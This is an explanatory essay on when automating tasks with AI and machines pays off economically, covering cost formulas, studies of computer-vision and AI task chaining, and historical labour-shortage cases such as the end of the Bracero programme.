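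Changing the number of tasks in an occupation has a different effect because it changes the demand for workers. Occupations whose list of tasks grew by 10% had about 3.3% higher wages and 14% higher employment. If changes in expertise had also worked through demand, they should have moved wages and employment in the same direction too.

The explanation assumes that demand grows strongly when workers become more productive, which may not have happened in bookkeeping. It also assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. Employment collapsed among telephone operators and in three kinds of machine operation, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge that these cases run counter to their model.

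Measuring expertise by vocabulary also causes errors. Physicists who devise "procedures for physical testing of materials" score low because the words are common. Executives also score low because their work is described in vague language, which probably explains why measured expertise and pay are negatively related among managers.

The same task can be expert work in one occupation and a chore in another. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a specialist skill for an editorial assistant but a minor duty for a professor. They expect AI that writes basic code to help senior engineers, who can concentrate on design, and to lower the pay of junior engineers, whose main skill is basic coding.

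Early evidence on AI fits this account. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT (King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026). Postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. Wages rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of a job and fell where it could do the specialised parts. The wage increase was small, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), and covers only the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

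### Automating a scarce skill

Automation can thus change how much people compete for the remaining work. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this can benefit most workers, and they use a simple model to show when it does.

In the model, a product requires equal amounts of a specialist task and a common task. Each worker has two hours. A specialist spends one hour on each task and makes one unit. Other workers are so slow at the specialist task that no firm hires them, and sharing the work between two people wastes too much effort on coordination. Firms then gain access to an AI system that can do the specialist task.

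Suppose there are 100 specialists and 200 other workers. Before the AI system arrives, the specialists make 100 units in total. Afterwards, anyone can spend both hours on the common task, enough to make two units. If coordination with the machine wastes 40% of this, 1.2 units remain, and if the AI costs 30% of that, each worker adds 0.84 units. The 300 workers together add 252 units, so there is much more to pay them with. The specialists may still lose, because each could previously earn up to one unit and can now earn at most 0.84.

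Without the 200 other workers, total output after paying for the AI would fall from 100 units to 84. Adopting the AI would then make no sense, though firms could still threaten to do so when negotiating the specialists' pay. The gain therefore depends on a large pool of people who can do the rest of the work. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call the favourable outcome a "Turing Transformation", in contrast to the "Turing Trap", the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's term for automation that concentrates wealth and power.

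The paper's clearest example is the taxi trade, where phones took over navigation and left drivers with only the driving, which most adults can do. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018. When the paper appeared, more than ten times as many people were driving for Uber, and taxi drivers' wages had fallen.

Medicine could change in a similar way, since diagnosis is a large part of what sets doctors apart. The United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons in 2021 and 3 million for registered nurses. If AI made diagnoses reliably, nurses could do more of the work that now waits for a doctor. In another case, a British landscaper wrote so poorly that it held back his business. OpenAI's software let him turn a garbled note into a polite email, so the client could judge him by his gardening.

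Agrawal and his co-authors suggest that engineers look for skills that earn unusually high incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills. This is close to the argument for starting with scarce skills, but they are concerned with inequality rather than profit. They leave open whether the owners of AI would have enough market power to keep the gains.

Success of this kind also makes it harder to justify automating the driving itself. Navigation software competed with a small number of people who had studied for years, whereas a machine that also drives competes with everyone the software brought into the trade.

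### Whether common skills are always cheap

Differences in expertise, as Autor and Thompson measure it, accounted for about a third of the variation in pay between American occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018. Premise 3 therefore describes a real tendency, but much of the variation in pay has other causes.

Some common skills are expensive to hire because the work is unpleasant. Miners score well below farmers for expertise, yet they earned about 8% more on average across the two years. Autor and Thompson quote Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that a blacksmith seldom earned as much as a coal miner because the smith's work was cleaner, safer, and done above ground in daylight. Many people could do such work but fewer are willing to, so employers have to pay workers extra for the dirt or danger, which they wouldn't have to do with a machine.

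Rules can also keep capable people from doing a task. In many places, nurse practitioners are not allowed to make certain diagnoses, whatever their ability, and Autor and Thompson expect doctors' associations to resist any change. The same rules may apply to a machine, in which case its maker doesn't benefit from the shortage of permitted workers.

A common skill can also be expensive when only an expert is in a position to use it. Almost anyone can type, but a surgeon who types up her own notes does it at a surgeon's rate of pay. She could hire a typist, but the typist would need to know what happened in the consultation. Filing travel expenses is costly for the same reason. Software that takes over such chores may save a lot of money even though millions of people have the skill, because it competes with the expert who does the task now.

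Rare skills don't always bring high pay. Dental assistants had a far higher expertise score than electricians but earned about 40% less. The score may be misleading, since dentistry has many unusual words for things an assistant can learn fairly quickly. Pay also depends on what employers can afford and how many people want the job.

These cases require a narrower wording of Premise 3. What a user would otherwise pay tends to fall as more people are able, allowed and willing to do the task when and where the user needs it. Instead of counting these people, a company can often look directly at what its customers pay now, including the value of their own time.

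### Opportunity or lack of demand

When nobody does a task, the reason may be a shortage of people to do it or a lack of demand for it. Christensen and Horn recognised both possibilities in schools. A school might offer few advanced courses because it couldn't afford the teachers, or because too few pupils were interested.

Low demand in each place can still add up to a good market. Suppose a teacher costs $10,000 for one course. That is $400 per pupil in a class of 25 but $5,000 per pupil in a class of two, so a school with only two interested pupils will probably not run the course. An online provider can combine such pupils from hundreds of schools. Christensen and Horn put the cost of an online course at between $200 and $600, presumably per pupil, which even the school with two can afford.

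A company can look for signs that people want a result they aren't getting, such as long waiting lists, high prices for the few experts available or the use of poor substitutes. Unfilled vacancies are another sign, though they may not lead firms to automate. The growth in Apex's enrolments was stronger evidence than any of these, because schools and pupils had chosen the courses.

Mollick's example of the missing cofounder looks weaker by this test. He cites a study in which about a third of Americans had thought of a business to start in the previous five years, but fewer than half of them had done any research on the web. Searching the web takes very little money or effort and doesn't require a cofounder, so a shortage of cofounders can't have stopped the rest. Many were probably not interested enough to pursue the idea and would have little use for an AI cofounder.

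## How to calculate whether automation pays

Once a company has found a result that people want, it can compare what a machine and a person would each cost to produce it. This turns premise 1 into a formula. Where a person does the task now, the machine pays if:

*F*/*N* + *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*r* + *eL* < *h* + *gL*

The left side is the machine's full cost per result, and the right side is the person's. A result can be anything a buyer might pay for separately, such as one processed invoice or one taxi ride.

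| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *F* | Fixed cost of building, installing and maintaining the system |
| *N* | Number of results it produces over its life |
| *c* | Running cost per result |
| *v* | Cost of checking one result |
| *p* | Share of the machine's results that are acceptable |
| *r* | Cost of repairing or redoing an unacceptable result |
| *e* | Chance that a machine error escapes checking |
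| *L* | Loss that an escaped error causes |
| *h* | Price of having a person produce the result |
| *g* | Chance that a person's error escapes |

The cost of human labor should include everything an employer pays. American employers pay about 1.45 times the wage, including benefits and other costs, according to the official figures that Li and colleagues use.

### A worked example

Suppose a system costs $1 million and will produce 100,000 results. Each result costs 50 cents to run and $3 to check. Nine in ten are acceptable, and a person redoes the rest at the usual human price. For simplicity, assume errors cost the same on both sides, so *eL* and *gL* cancel.

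| Cost per result | Competing with a $2 worker | Competing with a $60 worker |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Running | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Checking | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Repair | $0.20 | $6.00 |
| Machine total | $13.70 | $19.50 |

The same machine costs $11.70 more per result than the cheap worker and $40.50 less than the expensive one. Expensive workers also raise the machine's cost because they do the repairs, but this offsets only a tenth of the advantage.

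If the system produced 10 million results, the fixed cost would fall from $10 per result to 10 cents. The machine would then cost $9.60 per result where the worker costs $60, and $3.80 where the worker costs $2. It would still be more expensive than the $2 worker, because checking alone costs more than $2. If checking fell to 50 cents, the machine's total would be $1.30, which is less than the worker costs.

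The formula also gives the break-even volume. When people do the repairs at the human price, the two sides are equal at:

*N* = *F* / (*ph* − *c* − *v*)

Against the $60 worker, the machine saves $50.50 per result, so it recovers the $1 million after about 19,800 results. Against the $2 worker, the machine costs more per result, so it never breaks even at any volume. If each check costs 50 cents, the machine saves 80 cents per result against the $2 worker and breaks even at 1.25 million results.

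High volume can therefore make up for a large fixed cost but not for expensive checking. If each check costs $3, this machine is more expensive than people for any task they do for less than $3.89, however often the task comes up.

Errors can easily outweigh these costs. If the machine's results contain undetected errors one percentage point more often than a person's, and each error does $1,000 of damage, the extra errors add an average of $10 to the cost of each result. At 10 million results, the machine would still cost less than the $60 worker. If each error did $10,000 of damage, the extra errors would add $100 per result, and the machine would cost more.

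### Whether to check every result

A company can save the cost of checking by letting some errors through. Suppose the company competing with the $2 worker produces 10 million results and checks none of them. It pays 60 cents per result, and all the bad results, a tenth of the total, reach the user. The machine is cheaper than even a faultless $2 worker as long as each bad result does less than $14 of damage. A spam filter can work this way because an advertisement in the wrong folder does almost no harm, but software that pays suppliers probably can't.

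*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies under pressure to automate will increasingly use work that nobody has checked, and that hidden risks will build up as a result. More computing power makes automation cheaper, but checking still depends on scarce experts and on waiting to see how things turn out. The paper also suggests that chatbots and image generators found customers early because people can judge their output easily and at almost no cost. The prediction is plausible partly because a company saves money on checks immediately, while the damage may take years to appear.

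A cheaper model may make little difference to a company that does check everything. *NOVA* (2026) analyses systems that generate possible discoveries and then test them, and concludes that testing capacity limits how much they find when testing costs much more than generating. In the worked example, $1 million spent on running and checking pays for about 286,000 results. Halving the running cost would raise this to 308,000, while halving the checking cost would raise it to 500,000.

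### Estimating the costs for computer vision

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) were among the first to quantify this comparison across an economy. They identified the 420 vision tasks that Li and colleagues later studied, and asked people familiar with each task how accurate the work had to be. They then estimated what a system that accurate would cost and compared this with the pay it would save. They call the break-even volume "minimum viable scale".

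One example from the study is a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients. A camera that spotted spoiled food could save about $14,000 a year. Even the study's most basic system, assuming free data and computing, costs $165,000 to build and about $123,000 a year to maintain.

Most American firms were in the same position as the bakery. The vision tasks that firms would save money by automating account for only 23% of the pay for all vision tasks. That share would be 49% if every system were as cheap as the basic one. Costs have to fall exponentially for the share to rise steadily, because tasks differ so much in value. The most a firm could justify spending on a system ranges from less than $1,000 for some tasks to more than $100 million for others.

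Making a system accurate is a large part of the expense. In the equation that Svanberg and colleagues use, halving a system's error rate takes roughly 320 times as much training data. The equation comes from systems with accuracies of up to 95%, but about 40% of the tasks need more than that, so the cost estimates for those tasks are extrapolations.

The study's measures also explained about 11% of the variation in Americans' risk of claiming unemployment benefits between 2010 and 2020, slightly more than the best earlier index of automation. This is weak support for the measures, since few firms used AI in those years and something else about these occupations may explain the link.

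### How much of a task to automate

Svanberg and colleagues treated automation as a yes-or-no decision, while Li and colleagues let each firm choose how accurate a system to buy and keep people for the work it can't do.

They first measured how accuracy improves with spending. They trained an image-recognition model further in 80 set-ups, varying the number of possible answers, the amount of data and the size of the model. Each increase in data, training or size helped less than the one before, so each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

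They then needed to know how much labour an imperfect system saves, and for this they used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, entropy is the sum of −*pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. With logarithms to base 2, it is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle on one answer. Two equally likely answers take one question, and 500 take about nine. The share of labour saved is:

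*s* = (*H*task − *H*AI) / (*H*task − *H*required)

Here *H*task is the uncertainty at the start, *H*AI is the uncertainty left after the system has done its part, and *H*required is the amount left when a typical worker has finished. Suppose a zoologist must identify an animal as one of 500 species without error. If the system narrows the choice to eight equally likely species, the zoologist has to answer three yes-or-no questions instead of nine, which saves about two-thirds of the zoologist's time.

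Li and colleagues compared a small set-up with a medium one, which had four times as many training images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large. The table shows the share of labour each would replace.

| Possible answers | Small set-up | Medium set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| 500 | 35.1% | 75.1% |

Even the small set-up does most of the simple task. The complex task gains far more from the extra spending, but people still have to do a quarter of it.

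The calculation assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which people react more slowly when they have more options, but those experiments mostly concern quick responses. A zoologist may want to examine the whole animal anyway to make sure the right species is on the list, and the model has no separate term for the time spent on that check. The paper also mentions a field experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate.

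To set the required accuracy, Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people in July and November 2023. Respondents chose an occupation they knew and estimated how often workers typically make mistakes in each vision task, and how often someone would be wrong if they guessed blindfolded. The researchers averaged about ten responses per task. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task involves and how many possible answers each judgement has, and five researchers reviewed the estimates.

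The machine must therefore be as accurate as workers already are, by their own or their colleagues' estimate. Humans and machines then make errors equally often, as in the worked example, so losses from errors don't affect the comparison. But a buyer may insist that a machine make fewer mistakes than a person, and the steep cost of accuracy could then make many of these systems uneconomic. On the other hand, the model doesn't count any benefit from a machine being better than people.

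### Partial automation and shared systems

The rising cost of accuracy often makes partial automation the cheapest choice. Suppose a firm would pay its workers $500,000 to do a task over the life of a system, and can choose between three systems.

| Share of the work automated | Cost of the system | Net saving for one firm | Net saving per firm if 100 firms share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $398,000 |
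| 95% | $300,000 | $175,000 | $472,000 |
| 100% | $700,000 | −$200,000 | $493,000 |

A firm paying for automation alone should stop at 80% of the work, because automating the next 15% would save $75,000 in wages but cost another $100,000. If 100 similar firms share the cost, each should automate all of the work.

Li and colleagues find the same pattern in their estimates for the American economy. When each firm builds its own systems, 11% of vision-task pay is worth automating, with 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. The total rises to 96.7% if all firms in the same narrow industry share a system, and to 99.6%, nearly all of it full automation, if one system serves the whole economy. Even then, computer vision would replace tasks that account for less than 4% of all American pay, because most work doesn't consist of vision tasks.

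The firm-level share is so low because engineering alone costs $2.14 million at the start and $295,000 a year afterwards, or about $3.5 million over five years. Ten workers at $70,000 a year each would cost the same over that period. If a task takes up 3% of a worker's time, a firm needs more than 330 such workers before the labor saved could cover the engineering cost. More than 99.99% of firms would therefore automate none of their vision tasks, and the few that would automate some are large employers.

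These engineering costs come from a single IBM forecasting project, adjusted for later increases in pay, and Li and colleagues apply them to every task. Many systems may be cheaper to build. Svanberg and colleagues tested changes to their cost assumptions one at a time, including a four-fifths cut in engineering costs, and none raised their estimate from 23% to more than 33%. Li and colleagues' later estimate is below 23% even though it includes partial automation, probably partly because they assume six rounds of retraining a year instead of one.

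Complexity still matters when firms share systems. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on vision tasks, such as looking for suspicious bags. Most of these tasks have fewer than ten possible answers, and if firms in the same industry shared systems, it would pay to fully automate almost all of this work. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on two vision tasks with more than 250 possible answers each, and it would pay to automate less than half of that work.

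Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only as long as firms can't share systems widely. Svanberg and colleagues give several reasons sharing may be slow. Someone has to persuade thousands of firms to buy the same product, and a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may be no use for finding tumours on ultrasound. Firms may also refuse to hand over their data. One manufacturer wanted a system that could identify the part a customer needed from a photograph of the broken one, and outside developers are unlikely to have enough pictures of that manufacturer's parts.

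OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sell the same language models to customers in every industry, so these models already have much of the scale that vision systems lack. A customer may still have to supply specialised information, such as product details, but it doesn't have to pay for the whole system. The 11% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much office work is worth automating.

### Automating adjacent steps together

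In the worked example, the $2 worker kept the task because checking the machine's work cost $3. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a task may still be worth automating if the machine also does the tasks next to it.

The researchers describe a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. She could have AI do the middle three steps in a row and check only the report. They call this an AI chain. Adding a step doesn't raise the cost of checking, but it makes the chain more likely to fail.

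Suppose fetching the data by hand takes $2 of her time. Each time she uses AI, for one step or several, she spends $3 of her time giving instructions and checking the result. AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and she repeats the request until the result is right. Using AI only to fetch the data would cost $3.16 on average, so doing that step by hand is cheaper. But if AI is already doing the analysis and the report, those two steps cost $3.32, and having it fetch the data too raises the total to only $3.50. Fetching the data by hand would bring the total to $5.32, so using AI for all three steps saves $1.82. Adding the first step saves money as long as AI fetches the data correctly at least about 62% of the time.

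The saving depends on the final check being as good as several earlier ones. A report may read well even though the AI used last year's sales figures, a mistake the data scientist would have noticed at once if she had fetched the figures herself. In the formula, a longer chain lowers *v* but may raise *e*.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a job has ten steps, and each takes five minutes by hand or one minute to hand over to AI and check. AI always succeeds at five steps and nearly always fails at the other five, so a person does those by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the job takes 30 minutes, because each easy step needs its own check. If the easy steps are consecutive, a single one-minute check covers all five and the job takes 26 minutes. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing, where a teacher can hand over much of the preparation in one block, with tutoring, where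 similar work is scattered through a conversation with the student.

Chains can make the benefits of better AI arrive suddenly. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps, one of them hard for AI. They measure AI quality as the chance that it succeeds at a task of standard difficulty. As quality rises from 25% to 77%, the firm uses AI only for the easy step, and its costs fall gradually from 18 to about 12.5. Above 77%, it is cheaper to chain both steps and have a less skilled worker check the result, and costs drop to about 4 at 90% quality. A company that benefited little from the last few models could therefore still benefit a lot from the next one.

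To look for chains in practice, the researchers combined O*NET's task lists with data on which tasks people bring to Anthropic's Claude models. They used another model to put each occupation's tasks in a likely order. Tasks that people do with AI were next to each other more often than chance would predict. A task was about 4 to 13 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was too. People tended to use AI less in occupations where the tasks suitable for AI were scattered, though this result was clear only under the broader of two definitions of "suitable".

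Similar tasks are often next to each other in a workflow, so AI may do adjacent tasks because it is good at both. Demirer and colleagues don't claim that automating one task causes the next to be automated. The average run of AI tasks was only 1.45 tasks long, and the data don't show whether anyone passed the output of one task directly to the next. Long chains may be valuable, but these data provide little evidence that they were common.

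### What the formula leaves out

If the work would otherwise be left undone, there is no human price to compare with, so the right side of the formula becomes what the result is worth to the user. The left side also changes if nobody is available to make repairs. In the worked example, each machine attempt costs $3.60 before repairs at 10 million results. If users discard the one result in ten that is bad, each acceptable result costs $4. Someone who values the result at $10 would not have paid a worker $60 for it, but gains $6 by using the machine.

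The formula also treats the number of results as known, but a company has to pay most of the fixed cost before it finds out how much demand there is or how well the machine works. If the system competing with the $60 worker produced 15,000 results instead of the expected 100,000, it would fall short of its break-even volume. A company that waits a year may get a better machine for less, but it gives up a year of savings.

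Li and colleagues hold wages and the amount of work constant, and leave out new products. But a lower price may attract more customers, which spreads the fixed cost over more work. Workers may accept lower pay to keep their jobs, which reduces the savings from automation. A firm may also have to retrain staff and reorganise its work before it saves anything. If it can predict these costs, it can add them to *F*.

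### Competition among sellers

A machine that passes the test may still be unprofitable to sell. Suppose its maker pays the fixed and running costs, while customers pay for checking and repairs. At 10 million results, a machine that replaces the $60 worker is worth $51 per result to customers and costs its maker 60 cents. A sole seller could charge almost $51. If a rival offers an equally good machine, the price may fall towards the running cost of 50 cents. At that price, neither maker would recover the $1 million it spent on development.

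The total gain in this case is $50.40 per result. If the sellers kept 2.2% of it, the average share Nordhaus found for American innovators, they would earn about $1.11 and their customers would keep the rest.

Neither machine difficulty nor human competition measures this risk. A shortage of workers raises the price a sole seller could charge, but it doesn't keep other sellers out. A task that is easy for one company's machine is probably easy for its rivals' machines too. Some tasks in the grid's top left cell may therefore be excellent for users to automate but a poor basis for a business. A seller also needs an advantage that rivals can't quickly copy, such as exclusive data.

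A company that automates its own work is in a better position. The parts manufacturer would keep what it saved by recognising broken parts automatically, at least until competing manufacturers cut their costs and lowered their prices.

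## Whether a shortage of workers leads to automation

A shortage of workers raises *h*, the price of having a person produce a result, and may make a previously unprofitable machine profitable. If premise 3 is right, firms that lose access to workers should therefore automate sooner than similar firms that keep them, either by buying an existing machine or by paying someone to invent one. Instead of automating, they can also produce less of whatever needs the missing workers.

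### Expensive labour in America and Britain

In 1962 the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk tried to explain why American manufacturers in the nineteenth century often used more machinery than British ones. Land in the United States was cheap and plentiful, so workers who disliked factory pay could take up farming instead. Manufacturers had to offer at least what a farmer could earn, and even then they had trouble finding more workers. Habakkuk argued that this pushed them to use labour-saving machines.

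The economist Peter Temin objected in 1966 that interest rates, like wages, were higher in the United States. Buying a machine ties up capital, so American manufacturers paid more to use machines as well as to hire workers. As in the task model, only relative prices matter. If wages and the cost of using a machine are both 50% higher in one country than in another, firms in the two countries face the same choice between workers and machines.

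Robert Allen made a similar argument about the British Industrial Revolution in a 2009 book. British wages in the eighteenth century were high compared with the price of capital and especially of coal. The spinning jenny and the early steam engine used more capital or fuel to save labour, so it paid to develop them in Britain. In France and India, where labour was cheaper, the machines would have saved too little to justify the expense. Manufacturers elsewhere adopted them after engineers had made them more efficient.

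Jane Humphries and other critics reply that Allen looked at the wrong wages. His comparisons rely heavily on the pay of men in the building trades, but the jenny replaced hand spinners, who were mostly women and children and earned far less. Allen disputes the critics' figures for spinners' earnings, but they are right that spinners' wages are the ones that matter. An inventor who wants to replace spinners needs to know what spinners cost, and the country's average wage may be a poor guide to that.

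W. E. G. Salter argued more generally in 1960 that high wages give inventors no special reason to concentrate on saving labour, because a manufacturer gains as much from saving a dollar's worth of coal as from saving a dollar's worth of labour. The argument is weaker once an inventor has a particular machine in mind. A machine that replaces an hour's work saves twice as much where wages are twice as high, provided it costs the same in both places.

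Britain and America differed from other countries in so many ways that historians can't easily isolate the effect of wages. Economists have since looked for events that took workers away from some places but not from similar ones nearby.

### The end of the Bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico allowed Mexican labourers, known as braceros, to work on American farms for a few weeks or months at a time. At its height the programme brought in almost half a million a year. In 1962 the Kennedy administration raised the wage that farmers had to pay braceros by a lot, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on the last day of 1964. Supporters of the change expected it to improve pay and employment for American farm workers.

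Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, gathered archival records of where braceros had worked and compared 46 states. In 1955 braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm labour in six states and none of it in 23 others. In a state where braceros had been 30% of the seasonal workforce, wages should have risen by about 12% if farmers had not changed how they farmed, and by about 3% if they could only add more of the equipment they already used.

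Neither wages nor the number of Americans in seasonal farm work rose detectably in the states that lost braceros, compared with the other states. The results were precise enough to reject the predictions that they would rise.

Tomato harvesting machines had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest, but few growers used them while they could hire braceros. Once the bracero programme ended, growers in California adopted the machines very quickly. Adoption did not jump in Ohio, where growers had employed almost no braceros. Clemens and his co-authors found suggestive evidence of the same response in cotton harvesting and in preparing fields for sugar beet.

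Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers and citrus fruit lost workers under the same law as tomato growers, but they had no machine comparable to the tomato harvester. In five of these six crops, production fell sharply in the states that had relied on braceros, relative to other states, and stayed lower for years. The harvester itself was too rough for the delicate tomatoes that shops sell fresh. The shortage therefore led to automation where machine difficulty was already low and to less production where it was high.

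Representatives of the states that used the most braceros kept voting for the programme in Congress, which suggests that growers did not let it end because machines had already made braceros unnecessary. There is also little sign that farmers hired unauthorised Mexican workers instead. Officials registered more than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 as having gone home, and arrests at the border did not rise much in the next few years.

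The flat wages also suggest that rising pay is an unreliable sign that a task is ready to automate. In the model that Clemens and colleagues use, farmers who can switch to a machine do so instead of bidding against each other for the remaining workers, so wages hardly change. Rising wages may therefore mean that no suitable machine exists.

### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White landowners in the area depended on low-paid black labourers and sharecroppers. After the flood, the local planters who controlled the relief camps forced black refugees to work and tried to send them back to the plantations. Many of the refugees left for good, often for cities in the North.

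*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) follows 163 counties in four states from 1900 to 1970. It compares flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state, allowing for earlier differences between them and for geography, such as distance from the river and suitability for cotton. By 1930 the black share of the population had fallen about 14% in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones. The table shows how farming changed after 1925 in a completely flooded county compared with an unflooded one.

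| Year | Value of farm machinery | Mules and horses | Average farm size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | −7% | +5% | +4% |
| 1940 | +46% | +17% | +20% |
| 1960 | no figure | −37% | +119% |
| 1970 | +124% | no figure | +106% |

The differences for 1930 are too small to distinguish from zero. By 1940 landowners in flooded counties had bought more machinery, but they had also bought more mules, and the flood accounted for only about one extra tractor per 25 farms. The number of mules fell later, as mechanical cotton pickers became available. Cotton planters had to wait decades for a machine that picked cotton well, whereas California's tomato growers could respond at once because their harvester already existed.

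Landowners also brought more land under cultivation. They adopted machines that others had developed, and Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was probably too small to encourage new inventions. To check whether the changes were simply typical of land near rivers, they looked at counties near other large Southern rivers and found little sign of them. Their estimates for the 1960s are less secure than those for 1940, because more had happened by then that could have affected flooded and unflooded counties differently.

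Mechanisation doesn't seem to have made the landowners better off than they were before the flood. The value of their land did not jump, and they had fought hard to keep their workers. Machines became their best option only after they lost their cheap labour. Labour had been cheap partly because planters used the law and the threat of violence to stop black workers from leaving, so wages depended on more than the number of people who could do the work.

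### Ageing and the invention of new machines

A shortage that affects whole countries might give inventors more reason to respond. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) study how ageing affects factories. Workers over 55 do less of the manual work in manufacturing, so factories have fewer people to hire for it as a population ages.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They compared this with the growth in industrial robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. An increase of 10 percentage points in the ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about 3. Ageing explained about 35% of the variation between countries. In 2014 Germany had 17.1 robots per thousand industrial workers and the United States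 had 8.4. Using their model, they estimated that this gap would have been half as large if the United States had aged as Germany did.

Several checks make it less likely that other differences between countries produced this pattern. The result held when the researchers predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which later purchases of robots can't have affected. Ageing had no similar effect on the adoption of computers or hand-operated machine tools, which help workers more than they replace them. The response was also stronger in industries that relied more on younger workers and in those where the work was easier to automate.

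Firms in ageing countries adopted existing machines and also invented new ones. They took out more patents for automation technology and exported more of it, with no comparable increase in other kinds of technology. Through these exports, a shortage of workers in one country can lead to automation in another. A robot that a German company developed because German workers were scarce may be cheap enough for a factory in a country with plenty of workers.

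Patents provide a more direct test of whether wages affect invention. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hemous, Olsen and colleagues (2025) separated automation patents from other machinery patents and studied the firms that filed them. These firms sell their machines in different countries, so a rise in German wages matters more to a firm with many German customers. The researchers used data on 41 countries to estimate the wages that each firm's customers paid. When low-skill wages rose by 1%, automation patents rose by 2% to 5%, while other machinery patents did not change.

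This is good evidence that inventors respond to the cost of the workers they hope to replace, although a patent doesn't mean that anyone uses the machine. It is much weaker evidence about AI for office work, because many people could do the manual farm work and factory production in these studies. The studies show what happens when common labour becomes scarcer, but not whether a shortage of lawyers or doctors has the same effect. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* reports that the researchers want more research on how rising pay for skilled workers affects the development of AI.

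### Why a large workforce may attract automation

An inventor also has to consider how many customers a machine will have. Imas puts the number of American truck drivers at roughly 3 million. A machine that saved only $1,000 a year on each of them would save $3 billion a year, while one that saved $100,000 a year on each of 1,000 specialists would save $100 million. If both machines cost the same to develop, most companies would develop the one for trucking, even though the specialists are far scarcer and each costs more.

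Research on innovation gives this reasoning some support. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite studies showing that policies that increased vaccination led to more trials of new vaccines, and that drug companies developed more medicines for growing age groups. Ageing thus makes factory workers scarcer, which encourages companies to develop robots, and also increases the number of elderly patients, which encourages drug companies to develop medicines for them.

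Something similar happened in the British cotton industry during the American Civil War. The war cut off American cotton, so mills turned to Indian cotton, which needed different machinery. Inventors responded with a burst of patents for machines that made better use of Indian cotton, because it was now the more plentiful kind and the mills using it were the ones buying machines.

The cotton example suggests that the effect of a large workforce depends on whether the machine helps workers or replaces them. A machine that helps them has a larger market when there are more workers, because each one is a potential user. If the machine replaces them, a larger workforce may provide more work to take over, but it also tends to mean lower wages and so a smaller saving on each result.

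However, a large number of capable people does not guarantee a large market. Most people can read medicine labels aloud, but hardly anyone is paid to do it. The market can also be large when few people are capable, as with diagnosing rare diseases, because hospitals need a great many diagnoses. Developers should therefore estimate market size by counting the results that people want and would pay for, whoever produces them now. Market size is thus an objection to the argument's conclusion more than to premise 3, which concerns only what the user would otherwise pay for each result.

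### Data as a by-product of work

Work that people do in large quantities may also be easier for machines to learn. A firm can train a system on recordings of a million customer calls, but 200 calls would give the system little to learn from. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an economy in which every task is easier for machines to learn the more people do it.

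In Farboodi and her co-authors' model, each unit of a task that anyone produces adds one unit to *D*, the stock of data for that task. A machine's productivity at the task is *f* × *D*^*η*, where *f* measures how useful the data are and *η* is between 0 and 1, so each additional unit of data helps less than the one before. They often set *η* to 0.2 in their illustrations, which means a machine needs 32 times as much data to become twice as productive. As in the task model, firms use a machine when it produces more cheaply than a person.

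In the model, the amount of data depends on how much work people and machines do, not on how many people do it. A hundred fast typists produce as much data as a thousand slow ones who type the same total number of pages. Because human work produces data, workers gradually help train the machines that replace them.

Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on how easily buyers can replace the output of one task with that of another. In the model, *σ* measures this ease of replacement. A carmaker, for example, can't make up for missing brakes with more engines. When tasks depend on each other like this, people have to keep doing the ones with little data, and the data accumulate until machines can do those too. If tasks are easy to substitute, firms may shift production towards the ones that machines already do well. Those tasks then gain even more data, and the others fall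 further behind.

Farboodi and her colleagues prove that, if data from one task are useless for others, all tasks are eventually automated when *σ* is at most 1/*η*, which is 5 when *η* is 0.2. If *σ* is above that threshold and tasks differ enough in how useful their data are, people keep doing some tasks forever. If data from every task can help with every other, directly or through a chain of intermediate tasks, all tasks are eventually automated whatever *σ* is.

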